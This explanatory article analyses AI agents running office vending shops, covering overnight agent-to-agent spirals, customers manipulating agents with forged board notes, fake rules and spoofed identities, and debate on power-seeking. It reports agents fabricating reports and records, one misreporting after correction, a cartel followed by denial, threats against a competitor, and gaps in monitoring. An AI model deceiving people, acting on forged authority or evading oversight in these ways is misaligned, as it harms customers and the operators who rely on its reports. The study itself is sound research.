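The refund figure may make Cash look worse than it was. A shop with more orders will have more refunds, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it adjusted for growth. Some refunds were presumably owed because the goods never came. Still, Anthropic concludes that the business may have started to make money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it", which is reasonable given the other changes to the shop.

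Backlund's account helps explain the approvals. Cash was strict about margins at first, but when Claudius replied that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, Cash would agree to make an exception. They ended up with the same view of whatever they discussed. The approval rule made Claudius ask before giving money away, but Cash was nearly as easy to persuade as Claudius.

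A second approval is most useful when the second person knows something the first doesn't. In the case of the shop's onion contract, both agents missed the same legal problem. A product engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, with one side paying the other the difference if the price moved. It chose $0.65 as the middle of an estimated range and planned to get exact quotes afterwards. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which it finds unsurprising because both ran on the same model.

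### "Eternal transcendence" and the 27 notes

Staff sometimes woke up to find that Cash and Claudius had been talking all night. In the exchange Anthropic published, Cash writes in capitals that "eternal transcendence" is complete. It says the business has gone from $0 to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline" across four continents in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius calls this the ultimate recognition and repeats the duration, the money and the continents in its own list, adding "27 notes chronicling ultimate journey", which Cash hadn't mentioned.

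The $527 could be a real sales figure, but the four continents can't refer to the shops, which were only ever in North America and Europe. Claudius's agreement doesn't make any of this more credible, since Claudius could have copied the figures from the message it was answering.

The figure of 27 notes also comes from Claudius, in the same list as the infinite pipeline, and Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone checked it. If the notes exist, Claudius probably made them with its notes tool, which would make them offered records on a subject that no known instruction had assigned. Across its machines, Andon Labs also asked agents for daily reflections and monitored their supposedly private notes to study their goals, so not all such writing can count as spontaneous.

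These exchanges were common enough to show up in bulk analysis. Petersson said Andon Labs once used embeddings to group all the agents' messages by meaning, and a language model labelled the messages in one cluster with words such as "religious", "existential" and "transcendence". He did not say how many messages the cluster contained.

Backlund complained that the agents were wasting tokens on endless emojis. Their messages could also have taken up space in the context window, leaving less room for customers' orders the next morning. Neither company reports that an order went missing this way.

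### The refund crisis

Andon Labs describes a more harmful case in its August 2025 safety report. Customers were asking for refunds, but the Andon Labs staff who processed them by hand did not respond for a while. The manager agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, treated the delay as a catastrophe. In its reasoning, it described a "payment apocalypse" and "systematic annihilation", and declared that refunds were permanently blocked and customer operations destroyed.

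The text also mentions what seems to be the actual problem, which is that task 442 was blocked and the people who did the physical work had not replied for more than 30 minutes. A useful record would have listed the customers waiting for refunds, the amounts and a time to ask again. Andon Labs says the agent instead created many "practically meaningless" notes and tasks in the same style.

These notes and tasks could do more lasting damage than the reasoning. An agent uses its task list to see what remains to be done, and a real refund is harder to find among dozens of entries about annihilation. Rereading such notes can also make the agent believe it is still in a crisis, even if the staff have replied in the meantime. Andon Labs doesn't say whether this happened, but it reports that in extreme cases the perceived urgency made agents stop using their tools efficiently.

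The report is anonymised, so identifying this manager as Seymour Cash is an inference, though a fairly strong one. Andon Labs mentions only one deployment with several agents. It had a chief executive and two operations agents, and Anthropic's shop had Cash, Claudius and Clothius. The anonymous manager also writes constantly about its "empire", as Cash did. However, Clothius designed merchandise, which doesn't quite fit Andon Labs' description of running day-to-day operations, and neither company has confirmed the match.

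In a calmer excerpt from the same deployment, a claim became more certain as one agent repeated it after another. A customer had suggested selling gym membership cards, and the operations agent, which hadn't yet done the research, wrote that the idea "could" bring in more than $500 a month with "zero risk". The manager repeated the amount and the claim of no risk, dropped the "could" and called the result an empire transformation. Anyone reading only the manager's message would take the estimate for an established fact.

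### How two agents on one model amplify each other

Each agent reads the other's messages before writing its reply. If the first message is slightly too enthusiastic, a model trained to be agreeable tends to match the enthusiasm and add a little more. The first agent then receives the stronger version, and so on. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* suggests that small biases building up in this way may explain such spirals. *SPASM* (2026), a paper on simulated dialogues, proposes a similar feedback loop to explain how two agents drift out of their roles.

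Small increases in enthusiasm can compound over a long exchange. If each reply were 5% more intense than the last, the intensity after 30 replies would be about 4.3 times the original (1.05³⁰). If each were 5% less intense, it would fall to about a fifth. Enthusiasm can't be measured this way, but the example shows how two agents can sound normal for several messages and absurd by morning. During the day, a customer asking for a soda could interrupt the build-up, but there were probably few such messages at night.

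The two agents are more likely to push in the same direction because they share a model. In the system card for its Claude 4 models, a report on their testing, Anthropic describes connecting two copies of Claude Opus 4 and telling them to talk about whatever they liked. By the 30th turn, most conversations had moved to cosmic unity or collective consciousness. The word "eternal" averaged about 54 uses per conversation across 200 conversations, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic named this tendency the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state the conversations kept settling into. A footnote in its report on the shop suggests that the shop agents' messages resemble it.

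The shop's agents had a business to run and didn't use Opus 4, so the comparison isn't exact. But having a job doesn't reliably prevent the spiral. Opus 4 reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests that gave it specific tasks or roles. Early in the second phase, the shop used Claude Sonnet 4. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of Anthropic's later tests, lists consciousness as the main topic in about 72% of that model's conversations with itself.

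When Anthropic let two copies of Opus 4 end their conversation, they ended it after about seven turns, typically with thanks and before any spiritual content. Cash and Claudius may not have been able to end theirs. An agent's scaffold keeps calling the model, and Claudius had a standing duty to report. If a reply from one agent prompted a new turn from the other, even a goodbye would have produced another message. Closing the channel overnight might have stopped many of these exchanges without changing the model.

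Petersson suspects that both agents were helpful assistants "deep down", and went back to acting that way once their own messages had crowded out everything else. This fits the exceptions as well as the overnight messages, since Cash went from enforcing margins to approving favours.

Two different models can have the same problem, though. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents, often with a different model on each side. Most had a customer negotiating with a seller. They looked for agents that dropped their role and mirrored their partner, such as a customer's agent that began to talk like the hotel it was dealing with. This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of business, and began around the eighth turn on average. A different model might have given Cash different blind spots,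 but it wouldn't necessarily have kept Cash strict.

### What prompting fixed

Anthropic says that "more aggressive prompting" eventually solved some of Cash's problems, including the all-night talk about spiritual matters. It hasn't published the new prompt or any before-and-after figures. The change to Sonnet 4.5 may also have helped.

Other research also suggests that prompts help but don't fully solve the problem. Shekkizhar and colleagues told some agents that they represented only the customer and weren't responsible for the hotel's revenue. This helped modestly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still mirrored its partner in about two thirds of conversations. Making each agent state its role in a separate field with every message worked much better, cutting the rate to about 9% in the models tested that way. The equivalent for Cash would have been to fill in a form before deciding on each request,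 stating its role, the item's cost and the resulting margin. The forms would also have been a much more useful record than a conversation about a customer's difficult situation.

Newer models behave differently when left to talk to themselves. According to *Section 7*, part of the same outside summary, Claude Mythos Preview mostly discussed uncertainty, and its conversations ended in coherent loops 55% of the time rather than in emojis or bliss. This is an improvement in tone, but agents in such a loop are still not making sales.

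By the time of the 2026 interview, Cash and Claudius were running on a newer Sonnet model and had divided the work. Cash took on new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests and was better at not quoting too low. They still had trouble coordinating. Backlund described Cash telling Claudius in Slack not to buy an item because Cash would buy it. Claudius had already begun the checkout and didn't read the message until it had finished, so its cheerful confirmation appeared directly below Cash's instruction. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. A purchasing tool that let one agent reserve an item would have blocked Claudius's purchase.

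## Credits, titles and false claims accepted from customers

Customers could change the shop's records without touching its software, because the agents often repeated claims from Slack as fact. Happy Hour, the invented board of directors and the $5 MacBooks come from Andon Labs' anonymised safety report, so the agents involved may not have been Claudius. The election, the onion contract and the offer of a security job happened at Anthropic.

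### Happy Hour

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a Happy Hour in which everything cost $1, including expensive special orders. According to Andon Labs, a customer it calls Adam asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu. The agent said yes and added the truck to his order, bringing the total to $14.

Another customer, "Mark", found nothing he wanted in stock and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. Andon Labs calls this effectively a loan with abysmal interest, since the shop would receive $1 and owe $50 in goods.

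"Ben" then asked for 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent misunderstood and offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been a fair exchange. Ben told it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed that he was right. It then let him pay for the credit with the credit:

- Ben bought 1,000 × $50 = $50,000 of credit.
- He used $1,000 of it to pay for the purchase.
- He used another $13 for his Happy Hour orders.
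- He had $50,000 − $1,000 − $13 = $48,987 left.

On these figures, the shop received no money and owed Ben nearly $49,000 in goods. Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000, though the shop would lose only the wholesale cost of whatever he bought with the credit. But at Happy Hour prices he could have bought almost 49,000 items, and the agent had already agreed to sell a Cybertruck for $1. A rule in the payment software against buying store credit with store credit would have blocked the $1,000 step, and a limit on credit per customer would have blocked the whole sale.

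After someone questioned whether Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an "urgent financial alert". It estimated the cost of the goods at about $493,345 against $40 in revenue, and asked whether to revise some orders to avoid insolvency. It eventually cancelled orders from Happy Hour, so the shop never had to pay anything close to that. Andon Labs doesn't explain how the agent arrived at $493,345 or say whether Ben kept his credit.

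In the same alert, the agent listed Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection" and gave its balance as about $1,001. Andon Labs doesn't say whether Ben had paid real money after all or the agent was counting a payment in its own store credit as cash, in which case the shop had about $1.

### Scores that a customer asked for

A customer had asked the same agent to include a trust score and a business score in every message, so its replies opened with the recipient's name and both scores out of ten. Mark got 9 for both and Ben got 10 for both. Adam got 8 for trust and 6 for business when he ordered the Cybertruck.

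Andon Labs notes that the agent seemed far more focused on optimising these scores than on profit. The scores began as a customer's formatting request, and they were easy to raise because the agent awarded them itself and they had no link to sales or payments. Ben still had 10 out of 10 for business after using his credit to pay for that same credit. In the financial alert to the company supervising it, the agent listed the scores first among the results of Happy Hour, as proof of "massive customer loyalty and trust".

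Repetition probably helped the scores persist. A request made once on Slack can drop out of the context window, but every reply containing a score gave the model a new example to copy. Anthropic's staff similarly convinced Claudius to end all its messages with a specific emoji or sign-off, which did little harm because readers wouldn't take an emoji for a measurement.

### The election and the invented board

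While preparing to give Claudius an AI manager, Anthropic and Andon Labs had it run a staff vote on the manager's name. Petersson told Latent Space that one person suggested "Jimmy Apples" and convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, had reported that every Apple employee supported the name. Claudius added 164,000 votes and called the result revolutionary for democracy.

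Anthropic describes another inflated vote count. A staff member named Mihir suggested the name "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius believed the claim without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that staff had elected Mihir as the actual chief executive of the business.

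Accounts differ on how the winner's term as chief executive ended. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control and give the job to Seymour Cash, the agent they had already chosen for it. Petersson remembers that the winner persuaded Claudius that the vote was about who should be chief executive, got his friends to vote for him, and resigned the next day. Both versions could be true if the overseers asked him to step down. Neither account mentions any business decision he made, so the title probably did the shop little harm beyond taking up time, with Petersson recalling hundreds of messages in the thread.

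Limiting the poll to one vote per Slack account would have kept out the 164,000 Apple employees, but Claudius could still have changed what the vote was about after voting began.

An agent created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman, according to half a sentence from Andon Labs. Andon Labs doesn't say whether the customer suggested this or what the chairman could do. If the agent later deferred to the chairman on prices or spending, it would have been obeying someone whose only authority came from the agent's own announcement.

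Agents sometimes invented things simply because a customer asked about them. Petersson asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b who on its team made sure prices were fair. It had no team, but it described a pricing and finance department with four roles. When he asked for names, the agent reasoned that it should not fabricate real names, but then made up four names anyway.

Petersson also asked an agent on the same model for its latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. The agent supplied a link, summarized the report as finding no fire hazards, and claimed to have emailed him the full document. This fabrication is worse than the imaginary department because someone might rely on it. Andon Labs says practically all the deception it found involved an agent fabricating something to please a customer.

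### Onions and a security officer

The onion contract Cash had proposed set a price of $0.65 a pound. If the price rose to $0.80, the top of the range Cash had found, the shop would have paid the engineer 400 pounds × $0.15 = $60. If it fell to $0.50, the engineer would have paid the shop $60. Cash's terms included no fee for taking this risk, so the shop could expect a profit only if it could predict onion prices better than the engineer.

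Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach" when a colleague of the engineer brought up the Onion Futures Act. Anthropic says the law very specifically bans contracts like this, but *7 U.S.C. § 13-1* (2024) only bans contracts for the future delivery of onions "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", which broadly means an organised exchange. A private deal on Slack doesn't obviously fall under it, although other rules on financial contracts might still have applied.

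Dropping the contract was sensible in any case. But Anthropic doesn't report that either agent looked up the law, so they may have accepted the objection as readily as they accepted the engineer's proposal.

Claudius was also too quick to act on a report of shoplifting. A member of Anthropic's Education team claimed to have seen several people take items without paying. Claudius asked what they had taken so that it could message them and demand payment, though it had no way of knowing who they were. It then asked the employee to act as its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage.

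Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that its offer of $10 an hour was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down, adding that the job would need the chief executive's approval anyway. The report may well have been true. Claudius could have roughly checked it by asking someone to count the stock and comparing the count with recorded sales.

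### The newsroom trial

*We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (The Wall Street Journal, December 2025) gives the fullest account of customers deceiving both Claudius and Cash. Joanna Stern, the reporter who wrote it, looked after the machine.

At first, Claudius said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions", and it refused to stock cigarettes because of age limits and licensing. After more journalists joined the Slack channel, Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, took hours and more than 140 messages to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", two hours in which everything would be free.

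Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, extended the giveaway. He told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut every price to zero.

Around the same time, Claudius approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may be why its headline gives the loss as only hundreds of dollars.

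Stern had to approve purchases during this part of the trial. She presumably let these orders through, since she was testing the machine and had no reason to protect its profits. Claudius could change prices without her approval, so once it believed Barry, it gave away whatever was in stock.

After a week, Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 and added Cash as Claudius's manager. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices and special items. Long then produced a PDF claiming that the business was a public-benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, which in this case included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's staff. She also forged notes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales.

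At first, Claudius told Cash that the notes appeared to be fabricated and called them a fraud attempt. Cash told Claudius not to follow them unless one of four named journalists confirmed on record that the meeting had taken place. But after discussing the matter further with Claudius, Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything became free again. The Wall Street Journal does not report that any of the four confirmed the meeting.

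Their confirmation would have proved little anyway. By asking for "actual board member verification", Cash had accepted that the business had a board. The forged notes named people in the Slack channel as its members. Cash's four witnesses included Stern, who was running the test, and someone named Rob, who was probably Barry. Anthropic and Andon Labs knew who controlled the business, but there is no sign that either agent asked them.

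Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have broken down because its context window filled up, which made it easier to lose track of its goals and guardrails. This is plausible for Long's first success, which took hours of messages. It is less convincing for the board notes, because both agents had recognised the fraud and Cash had said what evidence it needed. Backlund's observation that the two agents tended to talk themselves into agreement better explains their change of mind.

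Logan Graham of Anthropic also told the newspaper that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the models that ordinary Claude users get. So those models might have resisted the journalists better, but nobody ran the same trial with them.

### How a claim became a record

In most of these deceptions, a customer made a claim, the agent repeated it, and the repetition became part of the history the agent used for its next decision. A repeated claim looks more reliable than the original because it comes from the shop and no longer shows that the only evidence was a customer's word.

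In the simplest example, a member of Graham's team tricked Claudius out of $200 by falsely saying it had already promised a discount, Graham told CBS News. Customers in the first phase had used real discount codes to bargain for lower prices. This customer only had to claim that Claudius had made a promise, though the Slack history could have shown whether it had.

Checking who made a claim can also fail if the software gives the agent too little information. Andon Labs' Slack integration used to show its agents only users' names. Some people copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Checking the name on the message would not have exposed them, because it matched the employee's. The software needed to show something a customer could not copy, such as a unique account number.

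In most cases, though, better evidence was available:

| Claim | Where | What could have settled it | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius had already promised a discount | Anthropic | The Slack history | $200 |
| Every Apple employee had voted | Anthropic | A count of the accounts that voted | None |
| A company rule banned charging for goods | Newsroom | A question to Anthropic or Andon Labs | Free stock |
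| A board had suspended Cash's authority | Newsroom | A question to Anthropic or Andon Labs | Free stock |
| The person asking for MacBooks worked for Andon Labs | Anonymised machine | A unique account number | None, because no order went through |

The agents could also have kept better notes of which claims they had not yet checked. If Cash had written "Long says the board has suspended my authority; Andon Labs has not confirmed this", anyone reading the note later would have known what to check. A note saying only "The board has suspended my authority" would have presented the forged claim as fact. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs describes a place in the notes or the CRM for recording the source of a claim.

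Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that a model will answer correctly when asked directly whether an action is illegal, but may not recognise that it is illegal when someone tricks the model into taking that action. Backlund said that Claudius usually resisted attempts to fool it in one or two messages, but always believed a story built up over ten or more. The 164,000 votes were an exception, since Claudius accepted them after a couple of messages.

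If Backlund is right, a second agent that saw only the claim and the available evidence might have been harder to fool than one that had read the whole conversation. Cash could have given such an independent opinion on the board notes, but it discussed them with Claudius until it changed its position.

### Refusals, corrections and human approval

The agents did not accept every claim or request from customers. In the first phase, Claudius refused the harmful requests from Anthropic's employees. Petersson said it was also fairly robust against familiar emotional tricks, such as a customer's claim that his grandmother would die unless it complied. Cash refused some requests for leniency but approved far more. Anthropic says Claudius became much better at good-faith business in the second phase, even though the company had added no new defences against manipulation.

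The agents also changed course when someone challenged them. One colleague's objection ended the onion contract, and another's stopped the negotiations over the security job. But these reversals depended on an honest person stepping in. An agent had also accepted Ben's correction to its arithmetic, which led to $50,000 of credit.

Some corrections failed. The GPT-5 agent that claimed to have a script for filling Amazon carts repeated the claim even after Backlund warned that he might replace its model or shut it down. It promised to stop using the script but never admitted that the script didn't exist.

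Human approval was more reliable for purchases and emails, provided the person wanted to protect the business. It kept the $5 MacBook deal from becoming an order and stopped the email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which an agent had drafted because a customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on algorithms. Approving purchases did not prevent an agent from promising credit or announcing a new chief executive on Slack, since neither was a purchase. Andon Labs said it would keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until it was certain that the models and its own controls could withstand such attempts.

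## Which records were required and which were chosen

Some of the shop's records exist because a customer asked for them, and these need a label separate from required, offered and chosen. For example, when a customer asks for a trust score in every message, the people running the shop didn't order the scores and the agent didn't think of them.

The table lists twelve records, with the main origin of each, what kept it in existence, and any public evidence that an agent used it again. The last column shows how certain the origin is.

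| Record | Origin | What kept it in being | Evidence of later use | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout prices | Offered | The checkout system | They applied to every sale, whether or not Claudius reread them | High |
| Balances | Required | Andon Labs' database | An error message showed one agent its balance, and it then spent nearly all of it | High |
| Slack history | Required | Slack | Customers quoted old messages back to Claudius | High |
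| CRM entries | Required or offered | The CRM | None published | Low |
| Reminders | Offered | The reminder tool | None published | High |
| Reports to the manager | Required, with additions the agents chose | The agents' Slack channel | Cash and Claudius answered each other's messages | High |
| Discount codes | Suggested by customers | Customers who quoted them, and perhaps the checkout | Claudius lowered other customers' prices to match | Medium |
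| Custom Concierge | Suggested by a customer, then named and announced by Claudius | Slack | None published | High |
| False security meeting | Offered, with invented content | The notes tool, then messages on Slack | Claudius repeated the story to employees | Medium |
| Trust scores | Suggested by a customer | Repetition in the agent's own messages | The agent cited them to Andon Labs as proof of loyalty | High |
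| The 27 notes | Offered, if they exist | Probably the notes tool | Claudius mentioned them to Cash | Low |
| The name "Vendings and Stuff" | Chosen | Prompts, merchandise and other machines | Agents used it in emails and in replies to customers | Medium |

No row contains a published case of an agent opening a stored note and acting on it. When an agent clearly did reuse a record, it usually didn't have to look it up, because a customer quoted the record, another agent replied to it, or it was still in the text the model received. The unpublished tool logs could contain cases of agents opening and using stored notes, since routine lookups that work are rarely written up.

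### The mixed cases

Checkout prices were partly required and partly chosen. The software required a price for each item before anyone could buy it, but Claudius set the amount and could change it at any time.

Discount codes are hard to classify as required or chosen, because none of the tools Anthropic lists for Claudius in the first phase creates them. Either the list is incomplete or a code was just a phrase that Claudius typed on Slack and later agreed to honour. If it was just a phrase, no software stored it as a code, and it lasted only as long as someone remembered to quote it. That would help explain why Claudius couldn't abolish the codes with an announcement, since there would have been nothing to switch off.

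Claudius needed notes because its context window was limited, but no known instruction required it to write any particular one. It decided what to save. Anthropic has published examples of suitable contents, but it is unclear whether the description of the note-taking tool that Claudius saw included them. If that description did suggest saving the balance, a note of the balance would be close to a required record.

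The account of the false security meeting is also an offered record, by the same reasoning. The tool was for preserving important information, and a meeting in which security staff explained why Claudius believed it was human would have been important, so recording it was an ordinary use of the tool. The record's origin doesn't explain why it describes a meeting that never took place.

Custom Concierge depended on both an employee and Claudius. Claudius would probably have gone on taking requests as they came if the employee hadn't made the suggestion. But the suggestion would have stayed one message in a Slack thread if Claudius hadn't named the service, announced it and committed to it with customers. Claudius contributed much less to the trust scores. A customer specified the format and Claudius filled in the numbers, though it went further on its own when it offered them to Andon Labs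 as a business result.

### How the shop's name spread

Anthropic says that Claudius "decided to name" its business "Vendings and Stuff". The published prompt from the first phase supports this a little, because it has blanks for the owner's name, the email address and the location of the machine, but none for the name of the business. Anthropic doesn't say when Claudius chose the name or whether somebody had asked it to.

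By August 2025, other agents were using the name "Vendings and Stuff". In Andon Labs' safety report, the agent that tried to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology signed its email "Operations Agent, Business Development, Vendings and Stuff" and introduced the business as a "B2B services company". The agent that invented a pricing department, which ran on an OpenAI model, also used the name.

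The email to the university could have come from one of Anthropic's own machines. The invented pricing department probably didn't, since Anthropic names only Claude models in its accounts of its shops. An OpenAI model running another company's machine could use a name that Claude had picked in San Francisco only if the name was in the text it received, so a person, or software that a person had set up, must have put it there.

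Andon Labs has published one such text, the system prompt for Vending-Bench 2, on the benchmark's page. In it, the model plays Charles Paxton, an agent working for "Vendings and Stuff, a company that operates vending machines in various locations". The company offers him no help and judges him on his bank balance after a year. The model is an employee here, whereas it owned the business in the first-phase prompt, and the company has the name that Claudius supposedly invented.

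Claudius most likely picked the name, and Andon Labs liked it and then used it for other machines and in the benchmark. But Andon Labs adapted the shop's code from the original simulation, and if that code already contained the name, Claudius may have picked it up there. Neither company gives the order of events, so the table rates the name's origin as medium.

People kept using the name in either case. Petersson told Latent Space in 2026 that most AI labs now had a vending machine running an instance of Claudius, so the agent's nickname spread in much the same way. Clothius put the shop's name on hats, which sold very cheaply. People in an office can still see the name on a hat after every message about it has left the context window, but the name doesn't return to the window unless someone types it.

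### Explaining the records by the set-up

On one reading, the records reflect the agent's tools, its instructions, and its training to please people. Claudius wrote notes because it had a notes tool, reported to Cash because it had to, and issued discount codes because customers asked politely. Anthropic favours this kind of explanation for the problems of the second phase, comparing the models' business decisions to those of a friend who wants to be nice.

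The set-up also explains some writing that sounds spontaneous. Andon Labs always instructs reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, to summarize their reasoning in writing, because some of them otherwise produce only tool calls. The software also prompted agents to write a reflection each morning. If an agent used it to examine its purpose, a reader might mistake the page for an unprompted diary entry.

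Everything a language model writes comes from its training and the text in front of it, so in a loose sense the set-up explains every possible record. The idea that the set-up explains the records is worth testing only if it means something narrower, that their contents closely follow the current instructions and requests and change when those change.

Training to please explains the records that customers suggested better than it explains the false security meeting. No instruction or tool required Claudius to invent a meeting. Its claims had baffled the employees, and a model trained to please might give them an explanation. But that doesn't explain why Claudius also wrote the story into its notes, where customers couldn't see it.

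### Explaining the records by useful subgoals

The other reading comes from an older argument about advanced AI. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and the book *Superintelligence* (2014).

1. An agent has a final goal, which can be almost anything. It might be to maximise profit, or to compile a perfect list of the office's favourite drinks.
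2. Certain means help with nearly all such goals. With more money the agent can stock more drinks and test them, and if someone switches it off it can't finish the list.
3. An agent that plans well enough will notice this and pursue those means, even if nobody told it to value money or its own survival.

Philosophers call such means *instrumental subgoals*, because the agent wants them for the sake of something else. Bostrom's examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Omohundro describes tendencies that appear in sufficiently advanced systems unless designers counteract them, and Bostrom says only that these means are useful for a wide range of goals and situations, so neither claims that every AI system will behave this way.

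An agent that loses its history every few weeks can pursue a long plan only if the plan is stored outside its context window. A capable agent that wanted to keep its goals unchanged would therefore have reason to write them down, make copies, and check that nobody had altered them. On the subgoal reading, the shop's notes, expansion plans and talk of an empire are weak early forms of this behaviour.

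The shop is a poor place to look for subgoals that an agent works out for itself, because its task already contained the two that matter most. The prompt included a profit goal and a bankruptcy rule, so gaining resources and staying in business were part of the assignment. An observer who sees the agent pursue money can't tell whether it is following the prompt or has worked out that money is useful for everything.

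In the first phase, Claudius wasn't good at pursuing money. It gave away tungsten and turned down $100 for a $15 pack of soda. Defenders of the subgoal reading can fairly reply that the argument applies to capable planners, and Claudius wasn't one yet, but that also means these records aren't evidence for the argument.

### What Andon Labs found about power-seeking

Andon Labs looked for power-seeking across its seven machines. By August 2025 it had found that agents often tried to enter new markets and win more customers, as anyone trying to grow a business would, but never went further. It had seen no agent try to collect sensitive information from customers, refuse maintenance or refuse to be shut down. In months of the deployment with a chief executive, it had not seen an operations agent overrule or get around a decision. The chief executive wrote about its "empire" and used the word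 "nuclear", but did not act on this language.

This modestly favours the set-up reading. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent simply following its prompt would try to expand in 90% of cases, and one pursuing resources as a subgoal would do so in 95%. Seeing an agent expand then multiplies the odds of the subgoal reading by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. Giving away a tungsten cube is more informative. If 60% of eager-to-please agents would do it and only 10% of resource-seeking agents would, seeing it cuts the odds of the subgoal reading to a sixth.

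Some of the expansion came from people rather than the agents. Anthropic opened the shops in New York and London because its employees there wanted them, and a customer suggested the gym memberships.

The finding on shutdown has a different weakness. Andon Labs reports no experiment designed to provoke resistance, which would require an agent to learn that a shutdown was coming, have some way to prevent it, and have a reason to care. The closest case in the safety report is Backlund's warning to the GPT-5 agent with the imaginary shopping script. The agent did not plead for itself and moved on to the next purchase, a $299 Apple Watch, but it had no obvious way to stop him.

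According to Petersson, the simulated shopkeeper that wrote to the FBI meant to stop operating and save the money it had left. It may have been trying to keep its resources, but it was certainly not trying to keep itself running.

Andon Labs could also have missed something. To save money, its real-time oversight agents read small, overlapping windows of messages, and the company says these overseers often can't tell whether an agent is telling the truth. The later searches through exported histories cover more text, but they also process it in pieces. A plan that an agent wrote one line at a time over several weeks would be hard to spot this way. The supposedly private notes would be the best place to look for such a plan. Andon Labs monitored those notes, but the safety report quotes none of them.

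### Anthropic's warning and the newer models

Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that criminals might soon use AI managers to finance their activities, and that in the longer term more intelligent and autonomous AIs "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight". Backlund and Petersson had a similar concern when they built Vending-Bench. They pointed out that many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require a system that can acquire capital, and they wanted to measure whether models could. Neither company claimed that Claudius was seeking power. A high score on Vending-Bench shows that a model can make money, but not whether it would try to without being asked.

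In a 2026 post on its alignment research blog, Anthropic calls AI agents' failures in simulated experiments "early warning signs." These failures include coaching people to disclose confidential information. Anthropic wants developers to study such failures before giving agents more authority, and mentions Project Vend as an example of the autonomy agents already have.

How newer models behaved in simulation is better evidence for the subgoal reading than any of the shop's records. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals desperate for stock. Petersson told Latent Space that Claude Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a customer dependent on it for supplies, dictated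 its prices and threatened to cut it off. He called this "kind of like power seeking". Controlling a competitor is also closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind than selling hats in a shop is.

But these agents, too, had orders to make money, and squeezing a rival served that goal directly.

Earning more doesn't always go with behaving worse, either. Petersson said in the same interview that OpenAI's recent models almost never lied or formed cartels in these simulations, though he added that they might just be better at hiding it. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did later propose a minimum price to its rivals. Another, GPT-6 Astra, now leads the Vending-Bench 2 table with an average of $15,514.70, about $4,300 more than Claude Opus 5. The table lists only balances, so it doesn't show how Astra earned the money. If the differences between developers hold up, they suggest that training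 is the cause, as the set-up reading would predict.

Andon Labs' office agent, Bengt, is an extended version of the vending agent with a camera, a phone number and its own spending money. The staff gave it a goal other than profit, which was to train a model to recognise their faces. It began offering to buy Backlund things on Amazon if he would stand in front of the camera. Nobody seems to have suggested the trade. Bengt used simple instrumental reasoning to work out that it needed pictures and could get them with money. It was entirely open about this, and the task required pictures of faces.

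### Taking away the notes, the profit goal or the reminders

The two readings make different predictions about what would happen if Andon Labs removed parts of the set-up.

If the set-up reading is right, most note-taking would stop if Claudius lost the notes tool. Sales might hardly suffer if Claudius seldom reread its notes. The loss could be greater in the second phase, when Claudius ran as several branches that shared only some memory, if that shared memory included the notes. If the subgoal reading is right, a capable agent would build a replacement, for example by emailing a supplier's account number to itself or keeping a list in a little-used Slack thread.

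A replacement alone wouldn't settle the matter, because a conscientious assistant with no interest in its own survival would also want the account number for the next order. The content of what the agent saved would reveal more. A list of supplier prices fits either reading. If the agent hid a copy of its own instructions so it could restore them in case Andon Labs changed them, that would be very hard to explain under the set-up reading.

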